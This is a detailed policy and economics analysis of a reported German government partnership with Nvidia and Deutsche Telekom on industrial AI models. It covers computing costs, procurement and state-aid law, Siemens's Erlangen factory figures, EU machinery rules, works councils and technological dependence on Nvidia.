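The proposal Handelsblatt described on 15 October would have connected the two projects. According to EconoTimes, it called for hundreds of millions of euros in public investment, and Berlin would have paid for computing capacity and model training through Deutsche Telekom's cloud. The state would have become a major customer of a data centre that politicians had praised for using no state money. The declaration the ministries signed four days later came with no such sum.

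EconoTimes did not link the reported €200 million to an item in the 2027 federal budget. The money would most likely appear in section 09, which covers the economy ministry, or section 30, which covers the research ministry, but it could be hard to spot. Spread over four years, it comes to €50 million a year, and the research ministry alone spends more than €20 billion a year. Officials could also pay for the first year out of general AI research programmes without creating a new item. It would be a clearer sign if parliament authorised the government to commit money to industrial AI models in later years.

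### What €200 million would buy

Suppose the government spent €200 million, towards the lower end of the reported range, entirely on computing. Large customers negotiate their prices privately, but the cost of the Munich centre allows an estimate. The centre cost €1 billion for 10,000 GPUs, or €100,000 each. If a GPU lasts five years (43,800 hours) and customers pay for 80% of that time, each rented hour has to bring in about €2.85 to cover that cost.

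heise online estimated the centre's power supply at 15 to 20 megawatts, or up to 2 kilowatts per GPU including cooling. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add at most 40 cents to the cost of each GPU-hour. With staff, interest and some profit, €4 per GPU-hour seems a reasonable average. A B200 alone would cost more, since the average includes cheaper RTX cards.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for €200 million | How long 10,000 GPUs could run |
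|---|---|---|
| €3 | 67 million | 9 months |
| €4 | 50 million | 7 months |
| €6 | 33 million | 4½ months |

Nvidia trained its first Cosmos models on 10,000 H100 chips over three months, or about 22 million GPU-hours, according to its January 2025 paper. At €4 per GPU-hour, the German money would buy more than twice as many hours, on chips at least twice as fast. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for its language model V3, which would cost €11 million at the same price.

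SOOFI is a more local comparison. If its 1,040 GPUs ran continuously for the five months before the project presented its first model, they would have provided 3.7 million GPU-hours. At €4 per GPU-hour, that would cost €15 million. The project's federal grant of €20 million would cover this but leave little for salaries, so SOOFI may have paid less.

Adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations is

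$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses per token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Nemotron 3.5 Super uses 12 billion parameters per token, and its extra training in Indian languages took 100 billion tokens. That takes about $7.2 \times 10^{21}$ calculations. A B200 can theoretically do about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ a second at 16-bit precision. If it reaches a fifth of that in practice, the job takes around 4,400 GPU-hours and costs about €18,000.

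Even a hundred failed training runs would cost less than €2 million in computing. The packaging-machine maker in the earlier example would need 460 hours just to label its fault reports and ask customers for permission. At €80 an hour, that would cost about €37,000, twice the computing cost of one training run, and nine other firms would also contribute data.

If the partners adapt Nemotron, they should spend most of the money on data and engineers. Physical AI will need more computing, because developers have to run robot simulations and generate large amounts of video. Unlike the B200, the RTX cards have special circuits for rendering realistic scenes, so a robotics project could make good use of these cards, which Telekom found harder to sell.

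Using 50 million GPU-hours in seven months would take about 10,000 GPUs, and no customer could currently get that many in Munich for that long. A block of GPUs the size of SOOFI's would take five and a half years to supply the same hours. The chips would be old by then, so the project would do better to buy its hours in stages as prices fall.

### Who would earn from it

Under the reported proposal, the government would rent chips from Telekom, which bought them from Nvidia before the centre opened. This would bring Nvidia little extra hardware revenue at first. Nvidia would earn more once the new demand led Telekom to order more chips.

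Telekom would gain a reliable customer. Abolhassan said that money, sites and even electricity are available for data centres, but that everyone offering them asks whether the operator can fill the building. According to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, expects demand for a much larger German centre to come only from government clients or from industrial users with their own production data.

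Höttges has complained about the EU's terms for a gigafactory for the same reason. He said operators would have to hold 60% of the capacity for the public sector, and that they could fill 10% to 15% of the centre at most. Bernhard reported that Höttges's investors could not finance that. A multi-year government contract for industrial models would be small next to a gigafactory, but it would ease this problem.

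The German state also owns just over a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, directly and through the state bank KfW, so some of the profit would go back to the state. This makes the deal a little cheaper for taxpayers, but it gives the government a reason to prefer Telekom over a rival with a better offer.

The €200 million is an almost trivial sum for Nvidia. EconoTimes reported quarterly revenue of $89 billion from the company's data centre business, or about $1 billion a day, so the full amount would equal less than six hours of that revenue if all of it went to Nvidia. Later sales could be worth much more. Factories that adopt a model built with Nvidia's tools will need processors to run it, and many will probably choose Nvidia's. New buyers also make Nvidia less dependent on a few very large ones. According to EconoTimes, one direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's sales in that quarter.

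Hintze expects Nvidia to contribute Blackwell chips, engineers, software and technical knowledge. He does not say which of these it would give away and which it would sell, and that could determine whether the partnership is a bargain. Five days before the signing in Berlin, Huang announced that Nvidia would donate computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety and security, according to Butcher (2026) in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*. The German government could reasonably ask for something similar.

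### Nvidia's stakes in German startups

Separately, Nvidia is investing in German startups. Of the four it named in Berlin, only Agile Robots works mainly on the kind of AI the declaration is about. It builds robots and trains their software in the Munich centre. Avelios Medical makes software for hospitals, and Mirelo develops AI that generates sound for videos. Reflex Aerospace builds satellites, and hartpunkt's *NVIDIA investiert in deutsches Start-up Reflex Aerospace* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to take a minority stake in the company.

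Stanciuc counts the four investments as part of Nvidia's commitment of nearly $10 billion in Europe. At least some of that money has already been spent, because Huang told his Berlin conference two days later that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion over the past year, according to trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026). The article's summary says the $10 billion went into 14 startups, but in the speech it quotes, Huang said the $10 billion was for the year and the 14 stakes were those Nvidia had announced in the previous week.

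Critics of such deals argue that Nvidia is financing its own demand. Nvidia buys a stake in a startup, the startup rents computing power from a data centre operator, and the operator uses the income to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia then reports higher sales, some of which it funded. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment similarly lent money to network operators that bought their products. Many of those operators went bankrupt, and the lenders lost both the loans and the customers.

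Butcher makes a milder complaint about the British and French investments, which he says all fit Nvidia's strategy. One of his examples is Foresight, a London company whose software helps builders finish data centres faster. Faster construction benefits Nvidia even if Foresight buys no chips itself.

How circular the money is depends on what the startup spends it on. Suppose Nvidia invests €30 million in a robot maker, which spends a third of it on renting GPUs. If the data centre operator spends half of that income on Nvidia hardware, €5 million returns to Nvidia as revenue. The other €25 million pays for engineers, motors, electricity and other costs. Such investments would make little business sense if Nvidia's only aim were to sell chips. The criticism of circular investment is much stronger for companies that develop large AI models, because they spend most of their money on computing.

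There is also a good case for the investments. German AI startups attract little private money, and a stake from Nvidia may encourage others to invest. If a startup fails, Nvidia bears the loss rather than the taxpayer. A minority stake usually leaves the founders in control, although Nvidia may gain some influence over which technology they use.

If a ministry gave Agile Robots a grant to train models on Nvidia chips, the grant would both raise the value of Nvidia's stake in the company and create demand for Nvidia's products. The grant could still be justified, since Agile Robots might well have the best proposal. But applicants should have to disclose such stakes, and the experts who judge the proposals should have no ties to Nvidia.

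### Tenders

A federal ministry must normally invite bids from across the EU for goods and services contracts worth €140,000 or more. At €4 an hour, that buys 35,000 GPU-hours, and any serious training project would need more. Handelsblatt's sources expected a ministry to choose Telekom, but it would first have to invite other bids.

Telekom could still win a tender. Leibniz University Hannover held an international tender for SOOFI's computing power and gave Telekom the contract, Kühn reported. That is a good precedent because other operators had the chance to offer a lower price.

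A tender can be open to many sellers and still favour one chip maker. Buyers may normally name a brand only if they cannot otherwise describe what they need, and they must then accept equivalents. Patterno's *AI High-Performance Server* (2026) lists a tender in Hanover for a server to develop the SOOFI models further. The tender specifies the performance class of an Nvidia DGX B200 "or a technically equivalent system" and gives the HGX B200 as an example. The HGX B200 is also an Nvidia product, which other manufacturers build into their servers, so Dell and Lenovo could compete for this order more easily than Nvidia's rival AMD could.

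A neutral tender would describe the job, such as training a model of a given size on a given number of tokens within 60 days, and let bidders propose any hardware that can do it. But if the job is to adapt Nemotron with Nvidia's software, the cheapest offer will probably still use Nvidia chips.

A ministry can commission research and development without an EU-wide tender if it does not keep the results solely for its own use or does not pay the full cost. This exception could cover the joint development of open models, since other companies would also use the results, but it would not cover renting GPUs, even for researchers.

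### State aid

State aid law is meant to stop governments from giving selected companies an advantage over their competitors. If Telekom won an open tender and charged the market price, the payment would normally not count as aid. A payment well above the market price could count as aid, as could a subsidy for expanding the Munich centre.

The most useful standing exemption from the European Commission's prior approval for this project covers research grants to companies. For industrial research, which means acquiring new knowledge for future products, a grant can cover up to 50% of a large company's eligible costs, 60% of a medium-sized company's and 70% of a small company's. Cooperation between companies, or with a research institute, can add 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%. For development closer to a finished product, the limits are 25 percentage points lower before any increase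 for cooperation. One company can receive up to €35 million for an industrial research project without separate approval.

The packaging-machine maker has 80 employees and counts as medium-sized. If it joined a research project with an institute and its own costs were €400,000, it could receive up to 75% of that, or €300,000, and would have to pay at least €100,000 itself. Siemens could receive up to 65% on the same terms. If public money were spent on this scale, industry would therefore also have to contribute a sizeable amount, which the declaration does not promise.

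Universities and public institutes are easier to fund because money for their independent research generally doesn't count as state aid, so a ministry can pay the full cost. If they publish the model for everyone on equal terms, the government also has less reason to worry that it is indirectly subsidising the companies that use it. These are practical reasons to run the project much like SOOFI, with research institutes in the lead and companies contributing data and tests.

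The current exemption rules expire at the end of 2026, and the Commission has been revising them, so ministry grants awarded in 2027 may face different limits.

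## Putting the models to work in factories

The Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen is the best public example of Nvidia's models at work in German manufacturing. About 1,000 people there make drives, power electronics and automation equipment. Siemens's best-known figures for the plant are up to 85% less engineering work and up to 20% lower costs, but its announcements don't include the measurements behind them. Independent studies have found smaller gains from AI, with losses at first in American manufacturing.

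### From a task to a tested twin

A company first has to choose a task, ideally one that comes up often, has a known cost and is one where the software's mistakes would do little harm. Inspecting circuit boards fits well. After machines have placed the components, a camera system compares each board with a stored reference for a good one. The boards in Erlangen keep changing, and engineers used to teach the system each new one by hand. This took several hours each time and production had to stop, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*.

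Whether the effort is worthwhile depends largely on how often the task comes up. Siemens wants its Erlangen plant to handle three to five changes a week, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens and NVIDIA advance AI-powered PCB inspection from Digital Twin to factory*. Suppose teaching the inspection system a new board takes six hours and software cuts that by 85%. A plant with four changes a week would gain about 20 hours of production time a week, while a plant that introduces one new board a month would gain about five hours a month. To judge later whether the project worked, a company should record how the old process performs before changing anything, including how many faults slip through.

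The next step is the digital twin. In Erlangen, one Siemens program supplies the board's design and parts list, and a second checks them and assembles them into a model of the perfect board, which engineers call the golden board. Cosmos then turns the model into photorealistic pictures of good and faulty boards, which the engineers use to set up the inspection system before a physical board exists.

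The quality of the twin depends on the company's records. Siemens' *Advancing with digital twin and intelligent PCB programming* (2026) notes that many electronics manufacturers still prepare inspection with fragmented workflows and manual rework. If the design file shows a black capacitor but the supplier has switched to a brown one, the inspection camera will immediately start rejecting good boards. That failure is easy to see, but errors in a twin of a whole factory are harder to spot. If the twin assumes that a line needs 20 minutes to change products and the real line needs 35, it will underestimate how long every plan takes.

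Engineers then test the software without touching production. For inspection, they should use photographs of real boards, including faulty ones, that were not used in training. Generated pictures alone would repeat any mistake in the twin, so the test would not reveal it. For robots, Siemens uses virtual commissioning, which means running the control software against a simulated machine before connecting it to the real one. Stephan Schlauss, who manages the Erlangen site, told the magazine Machine Design that this avoids expensive crashes during validation. The magazine's *Factory Tour* took place at a press event that Siemens sponsored.

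### From parallel running to daily use

Software that passes these tests should next run alongside the existing process without controlling any decisions. Both inspection systems check every board, but only the old system's result determines whether a board passes, and a person examines the boards on which the two results differ. Boards that both systems pass can still be faulty, so the company also needs results from later electrical tests.

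This stage takes longer than most project plans allow. If a line makes 500 boards a day and one in a thousand is faulty, the line produces one faulty board every two days on average. Collecting 60 of them takes 120 working days, almost half a year. To save time, a company can send boards with deliberate faults down the line, but this tests only whether the system finds faults that somebody thought of.

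The second Erlangen application, in which an AI agent proposes production plans, is harder to judge. Siemens says that when new orders arrive, the agent generates several scenarios, shows planners the effects of each and checks the proposals in a digital twin of the whole factory. The plan that the planner chooses can then be disrupted by late deliveries and broken machines, but the rejected plans are only simulated, and fewer things go wrong in simulation. A simple comparison therefore favours the agent. A fairer test would be to use the agent's plans in alternate weeks, once the planners trust them enough, and compare the actual costs.

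Handover should start with one product or one shift, and the company should decide in advance which conditions would make it go back. For inspection, the main condition is the number of missed faults. In Erlangen, a second AI check also helps decide whether each suspected fault is real. In planning, Siemens has agents draft the plan, but a person still settles it in a dialogue with them.

After handover, people tend to stop checking the model's performance. They notice a rise in false alarms quickly because someone has to deal with each one, but missed faults create no work on the line and may first show up as customer complaints months later. Mixing a few boards with known faults into every shift would reveal a rise in missed faults sooner. The company should also repeat its tests whenever a supplier, a lamp or the model changes.

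### What the Erlangen figures measure

Siemens published its figures in two announcements. The first was out by 19 October 2026 and the second followed on 22 October.

| Figure | What it refers to | Published baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% less engineering effort | Preparing production of a new board | Manual preparation, with no number of hours |
| Up to 40% shorter time to market | New boards | Several weeks to prepare inspection |
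| More than 40% fewer false calls | Good boards that the system flags as faulty | None |
| More than 5% better first-pass yield | Boards that pass at the first attempt | None |
| Up to 20% lower costs | AI-assisted production planning | None |

The first announcement's headline says virtual preparation "reduces" engineering effort by up to 85%, but its text says "can reduce". The second announcement, in Design & Reuse, lists the same 85% as a project target, and EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026) also describes it as a potential gain. Siemens probably considers 85% achievable and may have come close on some boards.

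Even if "up to 85%" were a measured result, readers could infer little from it about the saving on a typical board. If the saving were 85% on one board in ten and 20% on the other nine, the claim would be true, but the average saving would be 26.5%.

The accounts of the old process also differ. Siemens describes several weeks of preparation because teams had to wait for prototypes, while the dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung describes several hours of teaching by hand. Both can be right, since an engineer might wait three weeks and then work for six hours. The wait belongs in the time-to-market figure and the hours of work in the engineering figure, so applying 85% to the weeks would overestimate the saving many times over.

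The easiest way to reduce false calls is to let more doubtful boards through, so the figure needs a count of missed faults beside it, which Siemens did not give. For Wistron, an electronics manufacturer that uses Cosmos in its Texas factory, NVIDIA (2026) reports 5% to 20% better detection of defects. That is the right kind of measure, but it also comes from the seller. A plant can improve its first-pass yield by 5% only if at least one board in 21 currently fails at the first attempt, and many electronics lines already do better than that.

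The 20% figure is the vaguest because Siemens doesn't say which costs would fall. A 20% cut in overtime and express deliveries would be believable, but the same cut in the factory's total costs would be extraordinary, since most of those costs, such as materials, barely depend on the order in which the plant makes things.

Productivity figures for the whole factory are also hard to credit to AI, because Siemens does not separate its effects from those of other changes. The site uses more than 100 AI algorithms, but it has also bought new machines and reorganised work. Siemens puts the annual rise in productivity at 7%. It told Machine Design that AI, digital twins and robotics together had raised productivity by 69%, which would take almost eight years at that rate. Cedrik Neike, the board member responsible, estimated that AI could raise the automated share of factories in general from 30%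 or 40% to 70% or 80%.

Siemens has an interest in reporting good results, since it sells the software and shows the plant to around 3,000 customer groups or visitors a year. But it tests the applications in live production, which provides better evidence than a laboratory demonstration.

### A robot that moves boxes

The Erlangen factory has also tested a robot that comes much closer to physical AI. HMND 01, made by the British company Humanoid, has arms on a wheeled base. For two weeks, it took plastic containers off a stack and carried them to a conveyor for human workers. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Siemens complete proof of concept to test humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the robot moved 60 containers an hour, in two sizes, with a success rate above 90%, more than eight hours of uptime, and more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work.

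A success rate of exactly 90% would mean six failures an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. The true number was lower, but "above 90%" doesn't show by how much. The eight hours refer to uptime, which usually means the time a machine is available. Only the 30-minute figure shows how long the robot worked by itself without a break. When Siemens (2026) presented the trial again for the Hannover Messe trade fair in April, its press release mentioned the eight hours but not the 30 minutes.

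In that release, Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, said the partners had proved such robots "ready for real-world industrial deployment". The trial supports only the narrower claim that this robot can do one simple job at a steady pace with people nearby. Neither company published the cost per container or the speed of a worker doing the same job. A conventional conveyor system might do the job more cheaply if the containers always arrived in the same place. The robot makes more sense where their position varies, or where it can do other jobs for the rest of the day.

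Agile Robots, in which Nvidia plans to invest, says its robots can learn new tasks in hours instead of weeks, and that it has installed over 20,000 robotic solutions worldwide. The installation figure shows that the company has experience in factories, but not how many of those systems learn in this way. The claim about learning speed would be more useful with a failure rate, because a robot that learns a task in an afternoon and fails once in ten attempts still needs weeks of work.

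### What independent studies find

The most relevant study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found a J-curve, in which performance first falls after a company adopts AI and rises later. In a simple comparison, productivity dropped by 1.33 percentage points. Correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to adopt AI increased the estimated drop to around 60 points. That is too large to take literally for an ordinary factory, but both estimates show an initial drop in productivity.

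The losses were greatest in older companies. About a third of the loss in older plants came from dropping established management routines, such as tracking performance indicators, which a company needs to notice that new software is making things worse. Companies that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, though the study could follow only those that survived. Its data also predates Cosmos and today's language models. Newer tools may be easier to install, but a factory still has to reorganise its work around them.

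European results look better. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 companies and estimates that AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, without reducing employment in the short run. Medium-sized and large companies got most of the benefit. Using a 2018 survey, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023) also found higher productivity among German companies that used AI. Neither study is limited to manufacturing, so the gains may come partly from office software, which a company can introduce without stopping a production line.

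A gain of 4% and a saving of 85% are compatible. If preparing new boards takes 2% of a factory's working hours, cutting that work by 85% saves 1.7% of total hours. Erlangen has tested digital technology during live production for more than a decade, so it has probably already got through many of the early difficulties. A factory that starts in 2027 will probably have a first year more like those in the American study.

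### What is harder with 100 employees

A small manufacturer has fewer products over which to spread the cost. If two plants each save 5.1 hours on every new board and an engineer's hour costs €80, a plant with 200 new boards a year saves about €82,000. A company with 100 employees and 20 new boards saves about €8,000. If the software and its upkeep cost €40,000 a year, the first plant gains about €42,000 a year, while the second loses about €32,000.

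Small firms are also short of people. A joint Siemens and Nvidia team needed almost ten months for the Erlangen applications. In a small firm, the one engineer who understands the inspection system also keeps the line running, and would have to spend much of half a year checking disagreements between two systems. A firm with a single line has nowhere to move production if the handover goes wrong. It may also lack the design files, because contract manufacturers often build boards that their customers designed.

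A small manufacturer does have some advantages. Its owner can decide in a week, and a digital twin of one product family is much simpler than one of a site with 1,000 employees. Such a firm should probably buy a finished product for one task and insist on a trial with its own parts. NVIDIA's *Siemens Makes Factory Floors Smarter With Industrial AI* presents Inspekto, a visual inspection system from Siemens, as suitable even for small manufacturers. In 2025 the German initiative appliedAI also started a programme with NVIDIA that offers smaller companies training, advice and access to computing. Plattform Industrie 4.0 could provide results from ordinary firms, including those that gave up, which neither seller has much reason to do.

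### Safety rules for machines with AI

The law treats AI in a machine more strictly when people's safety depends on it. A camera that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near counts as a safety component, while one that only looks for bad solder joints does not. Engineers therefore have a good reason to leave the emergency stop to a conventional, certified sensor and let the AI choose movements within the limits that the sensor enforces.

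The EU's Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for every new machine. For safety components that learn and have what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must bring in an independent testing body. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a model that learns during development and never changes afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. Originally, these duties would have applied directly to AI safety components in machines that need an independent test.

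In July 2026 the EU changed this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the planned changes to the Data Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write the substantive requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These are the dates as they now stand:

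| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some that manage workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt AI requirements for machinery |

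AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Germany, Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML lobbied for this relief and that Merz pushed for it personally. Negotiations broke down over the issue on 28 April before the two sides reached a deal on 7 May, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that negotiators also considered exempting medical devices and toys but left them out. The change had been in force for twelve weeks when Huang and Merz argued about regulation in Berlin.

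The argument for the change is that machine builders should not have to prove the same thing under two laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the law's stated reason, that applying both "might lead to overlaps". But the exemption gives only partial relief, because much of what it removes will return through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Community news* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

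Until then, manufacturers have more freedom but less certainty. The Machinery Regulation still has no harmonised standards, the technical rules that let a company presume it has met the law, for AI. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards issued under the AI Act, where they exist. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit liability, on the latest science. Siemens has a department for this, but a machine builder with 100 employees will probably have to pay a consultant.

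The rules can also apply to companies that only use machines. If a firm adds an AI-controlled arm to an old press and creates a new danger that requires extra protection, the law may treat the firm as the manufacturer of the altered machine. The firm would then have to assess the risks and declare that the machine complies. Before signing a contract, a small firm should get the supplier to agree in writing to take on the manufacturer's role.

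### The say of works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council's strongest right over factory AI is its say over technology that can monitor staff. The courts apply this right to anything that can record how individuals behave or perform, even if the employer doesn't intend to watch anyone. It would cover an inspection system that logs which worker overruled it and a robot whose cameras film the people around it.

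If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay and shape a project, but it has no permanent veto. A typical agreement would specify which data the system stores, who may see it and when the company deletes it, and would bar the company from using it to discipline staff.

The employer must also tell the council about planned uses of AI early enough to take its suggestions into account. Since 2021 the council has been able to call in an expert at the company's expense when it has to assess AI. If a project would fundamentally change how the plant works, a company with more than 20 eligible employees has to negotiate the change with the council. The council can't stop job cuts this way, but it can usually obtain a plan that compensates the people affected.

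Holding these talks at the final rollout, as managers often plan to, is too late because the parallel run already records what inspectors and planners decide and compares it with the software's output. The planning agent in Erlangen needs particular care. Siemens says it weighs orders, materials and production lines. But if a company let such an agent assign tasks to named workers based on their past behaviour, the AI Act could class it as high-risk from December 2027, and the employer would have to tell the workers and their representatives before using it.

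Most small firms have no works council, so their owners can introduce AI systems faster. They still have to obey data protection and safety law, and they need another way to hear from operators, who are often the first to notice when a system starts approving defective parts.

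## Dependence on Nvidia and the alternatives

The plan could give German companies more control over their AI models and data, but it would not reduce their dependence on Nvidia's chips and would probably tie more of their software to those chips. Supporters and critics are therefore each partly right about technological sovereignty, which the government names as one of the partnership's goals.

### The two readings

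The government bases its case on open models and a data centre in Germany. Running an open model in Munich gives a machine builder more control than renting a closed one from an American provider. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia had already made this argument for the Munich centre. Telekom and the software company SAP are building what Schindera calls a "sovereign infrastructure" there for public institutions. SAP is supplying the platform and the applications, and both companies are selling the service they describe as sovereign.

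Two of the researchers who assessed the cooperation before the signing supported it with conditions. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich called it a necessary bridge, according to Glauner and colleagues. He argued that if a country shuts out the best available chips, it loses the chance to develop its own AI. But he wanted Germany to control how the computers are run and used, and to build up other hardware suppliers in the meantime. Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology liked the idea of models that companies can adapt and run themselves, but warned against confusing the partnership with sovereignty. He also thought hundreds of millions of euros was far too little.

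The harshest criticism came a day after the signing, from the Berlin advocacy group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026), by Markus Beckedahl and Joris Leander Kanowski, accuses the government of largely giving up on digital sovereignty, which France and Germany had made a top political priority in November 2025. It argues that events since then should have strengthened the government's resolve, citing the dispute over Greenland, a temporary shutdown of Anthropic's AI models and the throttling of the satellite service Starlink for Ukraine. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, Beckedahl (2026) adds that Nvidia's investments draw German startups into its ecosystem and so entrench its power.

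The group exaggerates when it says that nothing has happened since November 2025, because federal money helped pay for SOOFI, the German open language model, though SOOFI's developers also reserved Nvidia chips. The group's view of the chips is close to Ommer's. It writes that little currently works without Nvidia and that nobody is asking Germany to stop installing Nvidia's GPUs, but it objects that the government is doing nothing to counter the dependence.

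Opinion is also split at the European level. Draghi wants Europe to control part of the AI value chain, while von der Leyen thinks it can profit from AI without developing the breakthrough technology itself. The Associated Press reported on the day of the signing that Merz is among the European leaders who worry about depending on American technology companies. At the end of November, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the EU's draft strategy for industrial AI and asked for concrete steps to carry it out.

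### Six layers

An AI system in a factory depends on several technologies at once, and a company can control some of them without controlling the others.

| Layer | Who controls it | What a switch involves | What could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, with production mostly in Taiwan | New servers | US export controls, war or shortages |
| CUDA | Nvidia | Weeks for a standard model, months for special code | New licence terms, no more updates |
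| Simulation tools | Nvidia, partly Siemens | Rebuilding and retesting each simulated workstation | New licence terms, lack of suitable chips |
| Models | Anyone with a copy | Adapting another base model | Nothing for existing copies, but new versions could stop |
| Data centre | Deutsche Telekom | Moving files and software | Full capacity, no replacement chips |
| Data | Mostly the companies that hold it | Little, if they keep the originals | Lost files; foreign legal orders threaten secrecy more than access |

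### Chips and US export controls

Replacing chips early is expensive because the owner writes off hardware it has already paid for. The best time to switch is when the chips are due for replacement anyway. If the first GPUs in Munich last five years, that will be around 2031.

The US Commerce Department decides which countries and companies may buy advanced American chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let Germany and nine other EU countries buy them without a national limit, while the other 17 members, including Poland and Austria, faced caps. Those caps could have restricted a European project with Polish partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

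A company's access to advanced AI chips can also depend on who owns it. Under rules from October 2023, sellers need a US licence to supply the most advanced AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company is in Europe. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kuka among the robot makers building on its technology. Kuka is based in Augsburg but belongs to the Chinese group Midea, so the rule could affect one of Germany's best-known robot makers.

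A complete export ban on Germany seems unlikely. It would cost Nvidia sales, and Europe could retaliate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. But a ban is still possible. In January 2026 President Trump threatened Germany and seven other European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. Even under a ban, the chips in Munich would keep running, and Telekom would feel the effects gradually, as it needed spare parts and replacements.

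Dependence on Nvidia also raises prices. In recent years Nvidia has kept more than 70% of its revenue after production costs, which is hard to do against strong competitors. German buyers pay for that margin in every GPU-hour, even if relations with Washington are good.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is the software platform developers use to program Nvidia's GPUs. They write small functions for the GPU, called kernels, and Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made kernels for common jobs, such as passing results between chips. Nvidia has been improving these libraries since 2007, and they run only on its GPUs.

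Most AI developers use PyTorch, an open-source framework that picks the right kernels for the chip, and never write kernels themselves. PyTorch also runs on chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD. For an ordinary language model, switching to AMD chips may take two engineers four weeks, mainly to test speed and accuracy. At €80 an hour, that work costs about €26,000.

A robot system is harder to move to other chips because its developers may have written their own kernels for camera images and used Nvidia's tools to speed up the finished model. AMD offers a program that translates much CUDA source code automatically, but engineers still have to correct and tune the result. If the move took four engineers six months, their work would cost about €330,000. Nvidia's licence forbids reverse engineering compiled CUDA programs to make them run on other chips, so a company that has lost its source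 code can't move its software that way.

Besides CUDA, the Munich centre uses Nvidia's simulation platform Omniverse and Nvidia AI Enterprise, a paid package of tools and support, according to TechInformed. The package has a list price of about $4,500 per GPU a year, or $45 million for 10,000 GPUs before discounts. Other Nvidia software is free. ABC News reported that Huang presented OpenShell, an open-source program that stops AI applications from breaking a company's rules, at his Berlin conference. Free software can still increase dependence if a company builds its processes around features that work best on Nvidia's chips.

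### Simulation may be the hardest to replace

In this layer, Nvidia supplies simulation libraries, models and reference designs under an expanded partnership with Siemens, which supplies industrial hardware and software, according to 3D Printing Industry. A factory that uses both depends on a German supplier as well as an American one. This helps with sovereignty but doesn't make either supplier easier to replace.

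Omniverse stores scenes in OpenUSD, an open file format that other programs can read. The format preserves the shape and position of a robot arm, but another simulator may calculate friction and contact differently. A control policy that inserts a pin reliably in one simulator could jam it in the other, so engineers would have to adjust each workstation and repeat the tests. If each takes two weeks, a factory with 50 workstations would spend about €320,000 on engineers alone.

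One alternative is Google DeepMind's MuJoCo, a free physics simulator that also runs on other makers' chips. Another is Newton, an open-source simulator that Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research have developed under the Linux Foundation. Neither replaces all of Omniverse, whose realistic rendering requires Nvidia's RTX chips. Nvidia says ABB, FANUC and Yaskawa also build on its technology. They and Kuka are four of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, so a factory that wanted to avoid Nvidia's tools might find that its robot supplier already uses them.

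### Models and the data centre

The government's argument is strongest for models. A provider can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet, as happened temporarily with Anthropic's models, but Nvidia can't switch off a copy of Nemotron on a German server. It could stop publishing new versions, or publish them on worse terms, and German developers would then have to improve the old one or move to another base model. The estimate of €18,000 for adapting Nemotron suggests that the training run is cheap, but repeating the factory tests would cost more.

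Telekom runs the Munich centre and sells its computing time, so Nvidia does not control which German companies get it. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to let customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the move. Services built specially for one customer, which could include a custom training cluster, are exempt from some of these rules.

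Moving from Telekom to another German operator would therefore be fairly easy, but the new operator's GPUs would probably also come from Nvidia.

### Data and US legal powers

The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American authorities demand any data in the "possession, custody, or control" of communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, even if the server is in Frankfurt. The authorities normally need a warrant or another legal order. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never have to hand over French citizens' data under such an order.

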